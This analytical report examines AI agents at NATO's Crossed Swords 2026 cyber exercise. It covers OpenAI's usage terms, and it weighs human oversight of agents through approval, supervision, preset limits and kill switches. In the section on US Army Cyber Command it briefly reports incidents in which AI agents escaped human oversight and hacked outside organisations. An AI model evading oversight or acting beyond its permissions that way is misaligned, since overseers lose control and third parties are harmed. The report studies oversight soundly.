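OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), dated 29 October 2025, applied during the exercise. OpenAI announced a replacement on 21 October 2026, but it did not take effect until 20 November, two weeks after the exercise in Tallinn ended.

The 2025 version of the policy bars customers from using OpenAI's services for the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". That ban doesn't cover attacks on a range whose owner has asked for them. Customers also may not develop or use weapons. The policy mentions conventional weapons and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones, but doesn't specify whether attack code could count. OpenAI can hardly consider all exploits weapons, since it sells Red customers a model for writing them. It could still decide that an exploit built for a military operation is a weapon, though the policy doesn't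 make that distinction.

A third rule, which applies more directly, requires customers to get OpenAI's "review and approval" before they use its services for national security purposes. A military exercise with a special operations component surely counts, and OpenAI must have been content with the use, since it supported the exercise and then publicised it. The usage policy is therefore a weak basis for any complaint, because it gives the company discretion, which it exercised here.

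OpenAI's terms also ban automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as critical infrastructure and national security. Attacks on a cyber range don't carry those stakes because the infrastructure is simulated, but the ban would apply to an agent that attacked a real power grid without human review.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which replaces the earlier version, makes the company's discretion more explicit. OpenAI may now grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions" to some of its restrictions, for example for national security work, under written terms if necessary. The ban on automating high-stakes decisions now also covers actions, apparently to account for AI agents. These rules would apply to a Crossed Swords held in 2027 and would give OpenAI a clearer basis for permitting offensive training.

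Daybreak's own terms are narrower. OpenAI's help page describes the programme as "intended for authorized defensive cybersecurity work", which a critic of the exercise could cite. But OpenAI also lists "authorized offensive testing", including red teaming and exploit development, among the work customers do. The two statements are consistent only if "defensive" refers to the purpose and "offensive" to the technique. On that reading, training a red team for Locked Shields easily qualifies, but training staff officers to plan wartime attacks qualifies only if preparing for war counts as defence. NATO and most defence ministries would say it does, but that is a much looser meaning of the word than a software company has in mind when it tests its own login page.

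### The principles for national security work

In its July 2026 *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI states that it does not categorically exclude "offensive and defensive military operations". It rejects a fixed line between offence and defence, arguing that the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects.

The company instead restricts particular uses. It will not support mass domestic surveillance, or the use of its tools to escape legal obligations and oversight. It also rules out high-stakes decisions, including decisions about the use of force, "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". People may meet this requirement by setting conditions in advance, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time, rather than approving every action a system takes. These limits would not have restricted the organisers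 in Tallinn, because their agents could affect only simulated systems.

OpenAI's reason for rejecting the line between offense and defense holds for techniques. Defenders sometimes have to enter a machine that an intruder controls, and the steps may look just like an attack. But if the distinction depends on purpose, outsiders can't judge most military operations, because they won't know the purpose. The principles also leave open when a cyberattack amounts to a use of force. They offer little guidance to a planner who wants to disable a hospital's booking system or a port's cranes, beyond requiring that a person take responsibility.

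OpenAI's principles also cover its choice of partners. OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies, but it does not treat alliance membership as enough and also considers a country's democratic government, human rights and oversight. Crossed Swords included more than 40 countries, so OpenAI either checked each of them or relied on the CCDCOE's choice of participants.

### The Pentagon agreement

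On 28 February 2026, a little over four months before the principles, OpenAI announced a more contentious agreement to supply models for classified work to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main wording, which allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to its operational requirements and safety procedures. OpenAI named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

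OpenAI says it can enforce these limits because its models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards it operates, and its own security-cleared staff are involved. It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms. After criticism, the two sides added wording on 2 March against the surveillance of Americans, and the department confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the changes would make the company's principles "very clear". The Intercept (2026) disagreed, arguing that a week of muddled statements had raised further questions about how willing OpenAI was to do the government's bidding.

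That dispute was mostly about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Offensive cyber operations are not among the red lines, and the published contract wording does not exclude them. A lawful American cyberattack seems to fall within "all lawful purposes", provided a person makes any decisions the law reserves for people.

The agreement doesn't govern Crossed Swords, because the CCDCOE is not a party to it. It still shows how much OpenAI had accepted from a military customer by the spring. An exercise on simulated machines in Estonia was easier to accept than classified work for the Pentagon.

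Offensive training at Crossed Swords is therefore well within OpenAI's terms. The company's public description, "trusted defenders," fits the NCIA's staff and a government agency repairing its software, but it leaves out the officers in Tallinn who were learning to direct attacks. OpenAI could have written that it supports allied armed forces in both defensive and offensive operations, which its principles allow.

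### Other suppliers, price and dependence

NATO is expanding its cooperation with three American companies, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, and with the Slovak security company ESET, according to UNN's report on the Financial Times's coverage of Cyber Coalition. UNN also reports that NATO's spending on cyber defence has risen tenfold, but gives neither an amount nor a starting year, so the budget may still be small.

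These companies are not all alternatives to one another. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Palo Alto Networks, but not Microsoft or ESET, among the partners that may build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services. If NATO bought such a product for a second opinion, both opinions might come from the same model.

The price NATO pays is not public. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens a month would cost $300,000, but the actual bill depends on the models, the balance of input and output, and discounts for repeated text. Some of the use may have been free, since OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, but it is unclear whether the NCIA or the CCDCOE received any. The NCIA's general manager has said that the agency will use what it learns about costs to compare competing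 products, so NATO doesn't seem to regard the choice as final.

Changing supplier gets harder as people build more on one company's tools. OpenAI warns customers that a contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and under its national security principles it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership. Le Monde Informatique reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told a conference on 12 November that businesses would be only as secure as the frontier model they defend themselves with and the way they use it. Brockman had a commercial interest in saying so, because OpenAI was selling such a model. But if he is right, a customer with only one model has reason to worry about losing access to it.

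In 2025, the CCDCOE ran its planning assistant on its own server with models it had downloaded. Those models were weaker, but nobody could withdraw them, and the planners' questions stayed on site. Daybreak users send their text to models in the cloud, and even customers approved for the programme need a separate arrangement to stop OpenAI from storing it. This may not matter much for an exercise with a fictional scenario. The NCIA has more to lose because it protects real networks, and the terms it negotiated are not public.

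The supplier also decides when to retire a model. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026 and plans to remove the preview from its API on 1 February 2027. An agent built on the preview will need a new model by then, and its owners will have to test it again because the replacement may refuse different requests and make different mistakes.

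## What did the participants build, and what did the agents do?

The participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, but little more is public. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI described a new training component in which participants did this with Daybreak and worked alongside the agents. Fox and Lion also says they built, deployed and evaluated agents, while Zorz says only that they "built and tested" them. All three articles rely on OpenAI's own post.

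### Local models and a separate track

A few days later, the Polish technology site Spider's Web reported in *ChatGPT idzie do wojska. NATO ujawnia potężną współpracę z OpenAI* (2026) ("ChatGPT joins the army. NATO reveals powerful cooperation with OpenAI") that the organisers had prepared a separate training track on AI agents for the first time. It also reported that the exercise environment contained locally running models as well as Daybreak.

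Suciu (2026) wrote the other article for the American magazine The National Interest, and the Russian site InoSMI published a translation, *Учения у границ России: НАТО сделала ставку на искусственный интеллект* ("Exercises near Russia's borders: NATO bets on artificial intelligence"). According to the translation, participants used a "local environment" together with Daybreak. This term could mean the cyber range, a server in the building or the models on such a server.

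Neither article names a source for this detail. They appeared within days of each other, so both writers may have used the same announcement, or one may have relied on the other. Suciu is also imprecise, calling Daybreak a model and reporting OpenAI's "up to 300 billion" tokens as "about 300 billion". Local models are still plausible, because the organisers had run downloaded models on their own server the year before.

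If Spider's Web is right, some of the agents in Tallinn may not have used an OpenAI model. The organisers could also have compared a downloaded model with one of OpenAI's on the same task, though there is no public sign that they did. Such a comparison would have been a much better experiment than the planning trial of 2025.

The "separate track" is a little hard to reconcile with people working "alongside" agents. The track may have been a workshop for a small group, away from the main teams, or its members may have used their agents in the main exercise. Spider's Web reports that specialists checked how the agents performed on tasks in a simulated conflict, which sounds more like the main exercise, but an organiser could describe almost any task at Crossed Swords that way.

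### What it takes to build an agent

Someone building an agent usually starts with an existing language model. Suppose a company wants an agent to sort the alerts its security software raises overnight. The builder chooses a model, weighing skill against speed and price, and writes instructions on which alerts are urgent, what a report should contain and when to stop and ask. The builder then connects tools, such as a search of the network logs and a list of the company's machines. Finally, the agent needs permissions, for example to read the logs but not change them.

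Another program, called the harness, connects these parts. It runs the model's searches, returns the results and stops the agent at a set limit on time or cost. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so an agent's results depend on the harness as well as the model.

The amount of work varies widely. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) reports on Task Force Lexington, a new unit in US Army Cyber Command. Lieutenant General Eubank, who heads the command, described a group of about ten people who develop the agents and their harnesses and train the agents. Each agent, Eubank said, "is trained in a work role", much as a new analyst would be.

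Officers with much less technical experience also build agents. The U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (2026) describes an elective on the basics of AI at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The 130 students came from nearly every branch of the American armed forces and from other countries. Before graduating, they completed agents meant to solve problems for the units they were about to join. An officer can probably build a useful agent for a staff job this way, but it may have little in common with what a full-time team produces.

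These examples are from the United States and show only how much the word "build" can cover. The participants in Tallinn had five days, so they almost certainly used existing models rather than training new ones. They may have written a harness from scratch, filled in a template from the organisers, or given new instructions and tools to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Any of these could fairly be described as building an agent.

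### Deployment on a closed range

Deploying an agent means putting it to work where its actions have effects. A careful company does this in stages, first on a test copy of its systems and later on a small part of the real network. Someone has to decide which accounts the agent uses, what data it can reach, and whether it starts on a person's request, on an alert or at a fixed time. The system also has to record what the agent does, or nobody will be able to explain a mistake afterwards.

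Tucker describes operators who "built and deployed AI agents", and places the deployment "in an exercise". None of the reports on OpenAI's post mentions an agent acting on a real network. In a military setting, the word "deployed" may suggest more than this because it is also used for troops.

A range is a closed network, but Daybreak's models run in OpenAI's cloud, so an agent that uses both needs a connection between them. Its tools act on the simulated machines inside the range, while text goes out to the model and back. Models on local servers don't need this connection, which may be one reason there were some in Tallinn. The organisers have not published how they connected the range to Daybreak.

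The sources also differ slightly on when the agents ran. EconoTimes writes that participants built agents "for cyber operations", which would fit a workshop where people prepare agents and try them on practice tasks. The Russian version of Suciu's article says that participants built, used and evaluated the agents during cyber operations. This difference is weak evidence, because a translator could easily have introduced it.

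### How people evaluate an agent

Evaluating an agent starts with a task that has a known right answer. A cyber range suits this because the engineers who built it know which machines are vulnerable and what happened on each one. An evaluator can check whether the agent finished, how long it took, how often a person had to step in and whether it damaged anything it should have left alone.

Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent and any wrong step ruins the result, it will complete a 50-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). Real agents often notice and recover from mistakes, so the figure can be much higher. An evaluator can't work it out from the quality of single answers and has to test the agent on the whole task.

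The agent also has to attempt the task many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same instructions. If an agent succeeds in seven runs out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 40% to 89%. Ten runs of a long task might take a day or more, unless several copies of the range are available. Most evaluations would have to be rough in a five-day exercise that also includes building the agents.

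According to OpenAI, the participants at Crossed Swords themselves evaluated the agents. This makes sense as training, since a person who has watched an agent fail will be more careful with the next one. But if participants evaluated agents they had built, the results are weaker evidence of what agents can do. The organisers or OpenAI may also have kept scores, but neither has published any.

OpenAI's post does include results from other organisations that used its models. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which helps EU institutions deal with cyberattacks, used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed about 84 (95%). EconoTimes points out that OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own tools. Fox and Lion, citing the news site The Defiant, adds that the review covered source code, not live applications.

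CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik then released patches, and CERT Polska confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had seen.

These are good results, and ENISA's in particular shows that a published evaluation can include the number of projects, the number of findings, and a judgement from people who had not built the tool. But none of these results, including the 95% confirmation rate, can be used to estimate how well the agents performed in Tallinn, because finding flaws in source code over weeks is different work from running an agent on a live range.

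### Which tasks belonged to the agents?

Reports on the exercise mention many tasks, but they assign very few of them to the agents.

| Tasks | Who or what the tasks belong to | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber operations", without further detail | Agents at Crossed Swords | EconoTimes, Fox and Lion, Zorz |
| Unspecified tasks in a simulated conflict | Agents at Crossed Swords | Spider's Web |
| Reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, confirming vulnerabilities, developing and testing fixes | Daybreak's users in general | OpenAI |
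| Offensive and defensive tasks in cyberspace | People at the exercise, including cyber operators, digital forensics specialists and special operations units | Suciu |
| Managing offensive and defensive capabilities | Command staff, in the 2025 edition | Dall and Hladky |

The Daybreak tasks are the easiest details to mistake for a description of the agents in the exercise, because they are specific and appear in the same articles. Spider's Web explains that a specialist can give an agent a series of steps and assess the results, where previously the specialist would have examined every suspected flaw by hand. That explanation is about Daybreak in general, although the article's next paragraph turns to Crossed Swords.

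OpenAI's list is also a poor guide to what happened in Tallinn. It includes uses ranging from a government agency checking old code to a company testing a repair, and an exercise may not have needed most of them. Attackers at Crossed Swords, for example, had no obvious reason to write fixes for the systems they were attacking. The list also leaves out penetration testing and exploit development, which OpenAI permits for customers with Daybreak Red access, so an agent could have done something at the exercise that isn't on the list.

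The human participants' tasks are also a poor guide to what the agents did, because people may have done those tasks themselves. Suciu reports that digital forensics specialists took part, but a specialist could equally have built an agent to examine a compromised machine or examined it by hand. The organisers may also have wanted to keep some of the skills that Crossed Swords teaches for people, such as deciding when an operation should support soldiers on the ground.

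Suciu seems to connect the agents to both offensive and defensive operations. In the Russian text, a sentence on offensive and defensive tasks comes before the statement that "in particular" participants built and used AI agents this year. A strict reading would make the agents an example of those tasks, but the phrase is more likely a transition between paragraphs.

Kovacs provides better evidence by placing the agents in offensive training. At least some of them were probably meant for the attacking side, since an organiser who brings agents into such training presumably wants to find out what they add to an attack. Others may have defended the simulated network to give human attackers a livelier opponent. Agents could also help staff plan an operation.

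### What has not been disclosed

EconoTimes, Fox and Lion, Spider's Web, Suciu and Zorz do not report:

- how many agents the participants built, or how many people built them
- whether the builders worked alone or in teams, and how much instruction they had beforehand
- which models the agents used, and how many ran on local models instead of Daybreak
- what tools and permissions the agents had, and which simulated systems they could reach
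- the specific tasks they attempted
- whether they took part in attack, defence or both, and whether agents ever faced each other
- how many steps they could take without a person's approval
- how often they succeeded, how long they took and how they compared with people doing the same tasks
- whether any agent caused damage on the range or acted outside its instructions
- what OpenAI's staff did during the exercise, and whether any were in Tallinn

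The organisers have good reasons to withhold some of this. A detailed description of an agent that worked well in an attack would help a real attacker, and a list of its failures would interest anyone who expects to face such an agent. Those reasons don't apply to the number of agents or the size of the teams, which would reveal no methods.

A success rate would be nearly meaningless without details of how much help the agents received and how hard their tasks were. An agent that completed nine tasks out of ten while an expert corrected every other step might be less capable than one that completed five alone. Difficulty matters just as much, since engineers can build a simulated network that a beginner could break into or one that would defeat most professionals. A short description of one task, including the help the agent received and the result, would be more informative than a percentage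 for the whole exercise.

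## How were people kept in charge of the agents?

OpenAI said that the training in Tallinn emphasised human oversight, but no public account explains how that oversight worked. The press reported this statement in three slightly different forms. EconoTimes reports that participants "worked alongside the agents, with training emphasizing human oversight". Fox and Lion says the exercise as a whole emphasised oversight, and Zorz writes of "an emphasis on keeping humans in charge". All three were reporting on OpenAI's post, so they count as a single statement by the supplier.

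The organisers said even less. NATO CCDCOE titled its 2 November announcement "Exercise Crossed Swords tests cyber operations and multi-domain coordination", and the paragraphs Mark quotes don't mention AI. The summary lines by Kovacs and Tucker mention agents but not oversight. The closest thing to a separate account is Teige's 3 November newsletter article, which described the exercise as partly a test of the human decisions that keep cyber operations under control.

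An "emphasis" could mean that instructors taught oversight, such as how to check an agent's work and when to stop it. It could also mean that the organisers imposed rules, such as requiring a person's consent before an agent attacked anything. The EconoTimes wording fits the first reading slightly better, because it links the emphasis to the training. OpenAI was more specific about its work with CERT Polska, saying that researchers directed the models and checked the models' findings.

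### Approval, supervision and preset limits

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people approve, watch, correct or stop what an agent does. Suppose an agent is trying to enter a simulated power company's network. With approval, the agent proposes each command and waits for a person to accept it. Engineers usually call this a "human in the loop". With supervision, or a "human on the loop", the agent works on its own while a person watches and can interrupt. With preset limits, a person decides beforehand which machines the agent may touch, with which tools and for how long, and reads the record of its actions afterwards.

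Many systems combine these. An agent might search logs freely, change a firewall rule while an analyst watches, and need permission to delete a file.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes military AI as a spectrum of increasing autonomy, with analytic tools that collect data and find patterns at the lower end. The planning assistant that the CCDCOE tried in 2025 belonged at that end. Dall and Hladky could easily promise a "human in the loop" because the assistant answered questions and a planner had to do everything else. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues note in the Cyber Defense Review that people now use the word "agent" for systems "capable of action without direct human oversight". The promise is harder to keep with these systems, because an agent that needs consent for every command can make little use of its ability to act alone.

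OpenAI's wording is consistent with all three arrangements. "Worked alongside" suggests that people were present while the agents ran, which slightly favours approval or supervision. But a person working alongside an agent could also be doing a different task and check the agent's results later. Zorz's phrase is no more precise, since a person can be in charge of agents without watching them. The organisers almost certainly used at least one preset limit, because a cyber range confines whatever runs inside it.

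### When an agent acts faster than a person can read

The choice of arrangement matters most when the agent is fast. If an agent issues a command every five seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to check each command and its result, approving an hour's 720 commands one by one would take six hours. A supervisor who lets the agent run can read only one command in six, and the agent will have issued another six by the time the supervisor objects to one. That delay may be acceptable if the mistake was closing a port, which somebody can reopen, but not if the agent wiped the only copy of a database.

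Approval also becomes less reliable with repetition, because somebody who has accepted 300 harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one as carefully as the first. A person without the right expertise may not recognise a harmful command. Asking for approval works better for a few actions with serious consequences than for everything an agent does.

Preset limits don't depend on how fast people can read, but they do depend on people foreseeing what to restrict and on how the limits are enforced. A model may misread an instruction to stay out of a simulated hospital's network, or lose track of it during a long task, while a firewall that blocks the network works whatever the model does. Reviewing the agents' actions afterward requires a complete record and can't prevent damage that has already happened.

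The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that in routine work it is fine for AI to raise issues and a person to decide, but doubts that this is enough in a contested environment. It cites the shrinking time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in attacks, which by its count fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026. It projects an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

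A person still has time to approve an urgent repair in a day but would not in a minute, so the argument against requiring approval depends heavily on the projections. It also applies more to defence than to attack, because attackers can often choose their moment. An agent preparing an attack may therefore be able to wait for approval when one protecting a network cannot. If the agents in Tallinn were mainly for attack, speed alone would have been a weaker reason to let them act without approval.

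Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) describes a discussion at the CCDCOE's annual conference about the appropriate human role in AI-enabled operations. The account names speed and opacity as limits on human judgement. Opacity is a problem even when there is plenty of time, because an approver can see the command an agent proposes without knowing why the model chose it.

### What NATO's principles require

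NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its first AI strategy, in October 2021, and kept them when it revised the strategy in July 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Accountability and governability are the most relevant to who controls an agent.

The accountability principle calls for appropriate judgement and care, and states that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Someone must therefore answer for what an AI system does, but need not have approved each step. An officer who sets an agent's limits and starts it could meet the requirement, provided everyone knows who that officer is.

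Governability means that users must be able to interact with a system appropriately, detect and avoid unintended consequences, and intervene if it behaves in unintended ways, for example by switching it off. Approval and supervision can both satisfy this. Preset limits can too, but only if somebody or something can notice trouble and stop the agent while it is running, so a review the next morning would not be enough by itself. Traceability is another reason to keep good records, because nobody can assign responsibility for an action that the system never logged.

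These principles do not directly bind the CCDCOE, because the strategy is a political commitment by NATO and its member countries, and the centre is outside the alliance's command structure. They still have some indirect force. Every NATO country sponsors the centre, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation, and each has accepted the principles for the AI it develops or considers deploying. An agent that exists for five days on a range may not fall into either category. Participants from non-NATO countries have made no such commitment through the alliance, although their own governments may have similar rules.

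The NCIA's position is simpler. It is a NATO agency, so the commitment covers its use of OpenAI's models on the alliance's networks.

### Where US Army Cyber Command keeps the decision

The US Army has described the control of its cyber agents in far more detail. Task Force Lexington, the small unit that builds them for US Army Cyber Command, started in April 2026 with a handful of roles, including exploitation analyst and data engineer. By 12 October it had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). Such a team normally consists of people who defend military networks and hunt for intruders. The agents' roles include network analyst and analytic support.

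The task force trains each agent for its role and then tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment. People oversee and retrain it there, and over time they let it work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. Human operators then check its work and retrain it again before moving on to the next task.

The main decision people keep is how much an agent may do alone. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may continue without human intervention. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control* adds that commanders decide which operational risks machines can handle. Lieutenant General Eubank said in October that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop".

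The general seems to use "human in the loop" to cover more than approval of each action. Ceder writes that every team of agents checked in with the human team daily. An agent can do a great deal between check-ins. The staff may also approve some actions, but watching routine work and checking it afterwards are closer to supervision and review. OpenAI's term "human oversight" is even vaguer, so it is a poor guide to what happened in Tallinn.

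Eubank said the command is cautious because it is still learning about the technology. It treats each agent like a human operator with basic skills, so "they're only allowed to do so much". The guardrails draw on what people have learned over the years about running, defending and attacking networks, and the command loosens them as the agents learn. Lawrence mentions recent incidents in which agents from leading AI companies escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations. Eubank said none of the command's own agents had strayed so far.

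Competition and speed are the reasons for giving agents more freedom. Army officials argue that adversaries already use AI against the United States, and AFCEA reports that the command created the task force to deal with the conflict between speed, scale and risk. Eubank said an agent could complete in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. That speed also makes oversight difficult. Even if checking the work took only a tenth as long as doing it by hand, an officer would need about 18 days to review what the agent produced in two.

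Another Army programme, Project Griffin, is designed for agents that take defensive actions by themselves, such as changing firewalls and repairing vulnerable software. The Army wants an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026). The agents would act within preset limits, and people could intervene. The kill switch is very close to what NATO's governability principle requires.

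An undo function is more useful in defence than in attack. A defender can restore an old firewall rule, but an attacker can't make an opponent forget an intrusion or reliably repair a failed power system. In real offensive operations, more of the human control therefore has to come before the agent acts. That difference disappears on a cyber range, where engineers can restore the simulated machines after either kind of mistake. Participants in Tallinn could safely have given an attacking agent more freedom than a commander should allow in a real operation, so the missing details about approval matter more when judging the training.

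## What did NATO say it learned?

NATO and the CCDCOE do not appear to have published any results from the agents at Crossed Swords. A news search on 6 December 2026, a month after the exercise ended, found no closing statement from the organisers. The search could easily have missed one on the centre's own website, in an interview with the exercise director or in a participating country's account. The statements in the press were about the plan for the exercise or NATO's use of AI in general.

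### Who spoke about what

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Subject | What the speaker offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDCOE | 2 November | Crossed Swords | The plan for the week and the number of participants |
| OpenAI | 17 November | Crossed Swords | A description of the training with agents |
| OpenAI | 17 November | NATO's use of its models | The token figure and a favourable judgement |
| Dylan Browne, general manager of the NCIA | 17 November | NATO's use of OpenAI's models | What the agency expects to learn |
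| Dylan Browne | 17 November | Military technology in general | A call for faster adoption |
| Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general | Early December | Cyber threats and spending | A warning about the speed of attacks |

The CCDCOE ran the exercise and was best placed to report lessons, but it published its announcement on the opening day. Kovacs's article on the agents came out the next morning. Both were too early to include results.

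After Locked Shields in April, a representative of the centre named language models as the most novel cyber lesson, so a similar remark about Crossed Swords would not have been surprising. But detailed accounts often come late. Researchers published the results of the AI experiment at Cyber Coalition 2022 in 2023, and one American account of Crossed Swords 2025 appeared only in 2026. The lack of results after a month is therefore not evidence that the agents did badly.

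OpenAI came closest to stating a lesson. It said NATO's early use of its tools "shows how capable cyber defenders can put frontier models to work" (frontier models are the most advanced ones). EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also credited the work with building expertise among the multinational teams that protect allied networks. Both claims are plausible, but they come from a supplier describing its own customer, and the only figure OpenAI gives for NATO's use is the number of tokens, which doesn't measure results.

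### Browne's statement

OpenAI's post also quotes Browne, whose agency runs NATO's networks, and Zorz gives the longest extract. Browne said, "As we scale adoption, we will build a deeper understanding of token ...", usage patterns and the economics of AI models. The agency would use this to keep costs down, compare competing products and decide what to buy.

Browne expects to learn these things as more of NATO uses the models. The extract contains no findings about what the models have done so far, and it doesn't mention agents or Crossed Swords, which the NCIA did not organise. A reader could mistake the quotation for a lesson from the Tallinn exercise, because Zorz places it directly after the paragraph on Crossed Swords.

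At the time of the statement, NATO was already using up to 300 billion tokens in a month, and the head of the responsible agency still expected to find out what drives that use and what it costs. Some of this can be learned only through wider use, because a small pilot can't show how much thousands of people will use a tool or how often their agents will repeat steps.

Token consumption is also a poor guide unless the agency knows what results the tokens produce. Suppose two models each cost $1 per million tokens. The first uses 2 million tokens per attempt at a task and succeeds 40% of the time, so a completed task costs $5 on average. The second uses 3 million tokens per attempt but succeeds 90% of the time, so a completed task costs about $3.33. A buyer who looked only at token consumption would choose the first model, even though it costs more per completed task.

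Crossed Swords could have provided this kind of information if the organisers had recorded the cost of each success for Daybreak and any local models. No public evidence shows that the NCIA received such records.

Browne spoke at the opening of the NCIA's NATO Edge conference in İzmir, Turkey, on the same day as OpenAI's post. EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026) reports that he wanted new capabilities ready before a conflict starts. He said NATO's leaders had agreed to adopt advanced AI models and set up a "transatlantic warfighting cloud", a digital environment linking command centres with aircraft, ships and submarines. The NCIA also planned €2.7 billion in business opportunities over two years, in areas including AI and cybersecurity.

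NATO's leaders had therefore decided to adopt such models before anyone published lessons from the agents in Tallinn. Results from the exercise could still influence which products the alliance buys and how much autonomy it gives them, but they are unlikely to determine whether it uses AI.

### The view from NATO headquarters

Ellermann-Kingombe, who is responsible for cyber and digital transformation, spoke about AI mainly as a threat. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає компанії OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) ("NATO brings in OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats") reports that he said years could once pass between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, and that AI could shorten this to hours or even minutes. NATO's yearly spending on cyber defence had grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, partly in response to threats from Russia, China, North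 Korea and Iran. The article also reports that the alliance insists on human control of AI systems.

InternetUA got these remarks through two other outlets, so the wording may have changed. They do indicate the rough size of the tenfold increase in spending, and at that size the budget is substantial. The warning that attacks are getting faster is a reason to experiment with agents, but it isn't evidence of how well the agents in Tallinn performed.

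DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* that the alliance is using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. This is defensive work on real software, closer to what two EU bodies did with several companies' models than to an exercise on a cyber range.

### What the European agencies measured

The EU bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, produced the best-measured result in OpenAI's announcement. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them. OpenAI took the figures from a joint report the two bodies issued in November. The reviewers' tools included OpenAI's models, accessed through Daybreak, and its Codex security plug-in.

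A high confirmation rate is valuable because false reports waste the time of maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how this problem affected curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project stopped paying rewards for bug reports. By April, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore", slop being careless AI output. The number of reports had risen and many people still used AI to write them, but a larger share proved genuine than in 2024. Stenberg then worried that so many good reports would overwhelm projects without enough people to deal with them, since even a tool that is right 95% of the time can give a small team more work than it can finish.

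The 95% also covers only the issues that maintainers assessed. In its account, OpenAI doesn't specify how many others the models raised or how the 88 were chosen. If the models had raised 200 and only half of the remaining 112 were genuine, the overall rate would be 70%. Maintainers may well have started with the most convincing reports, which would make the first 88 more likely to be genuine than the rest. But the 88 may also have been nearly all the issues raised, since that is only about three per project.

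The confirmation rate also does not measure how many flaws the models missed. A tool that reports five flaws, all of them real, in a program that contains 20 has a perfect confirmation rate but has missed three-quarters of the flaws. To estimate the share missed, the reviewers would have needed programs with known flaws or a second team of experts to search the same code. The rate does not measure severity either, because maintainers can confirm trivial flaws.

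The main problem for a buyer such as the NCIA is that OpenAI's models have no separate acceptance rate, and a buyer can't use the combined rate to choose between OpenAI and a competitor. Maintainers rejected about four of the 88 issues. If OpenAI's tools had raised 22 of the 88, their acceptance rate could be anywhere from 82%, if all four rejected issues were theirs, to 100%, if none were.

OpenAI concluded that the results showed the value of combining AI tools with human expertise. That is probably right, but the figures don't establish it, because they don't show what the experts found without the models or what happened when nobody checked the models' reports.

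The announcement's other two results are smaller and easier to interpret. ENISA used OpenAI's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and developers have published fixes for all four. CERT Polska found the six flaws in MikroTik's equipment with the models' help and told the manufacturer before the public. Those flaws have fixes too. A published fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, because the developer thought it worth changing the product. But OpenAI chose to report these ten successes, so they can't show how often similar searches found nothing.

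### What a useful result from Tallinn would contain

To report a result from Crossed Swords, the organisers would need to describe the task and explain how they decided whether a team had succeeded. The description could be general, for example that each team had four hours to find which of 40 simulated machines an intruder controlled.

The next step is a comparison with people who had no agents, but chance can strongly affect the result with so few teams. For example, six of 12 teams, picked at random, might use agents and all succeed, while three of the other six fail. Even if agents made no difference and the same three teams were always going to fail, all three would land in the group without agents about 9% of the time.

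The organisers could learn more from the same 12 teams by giving each team two tasks of similar difficulty, one with agents and one without. Half the teams would use the agents on the first task, and the rest on the second. Each team's results with agents could then be compared with its own results without them, and practice from the first task would help both sets of results equally. This would also avoid the main weakness of the 2025 planning trial, in which everyone worked without AI first.

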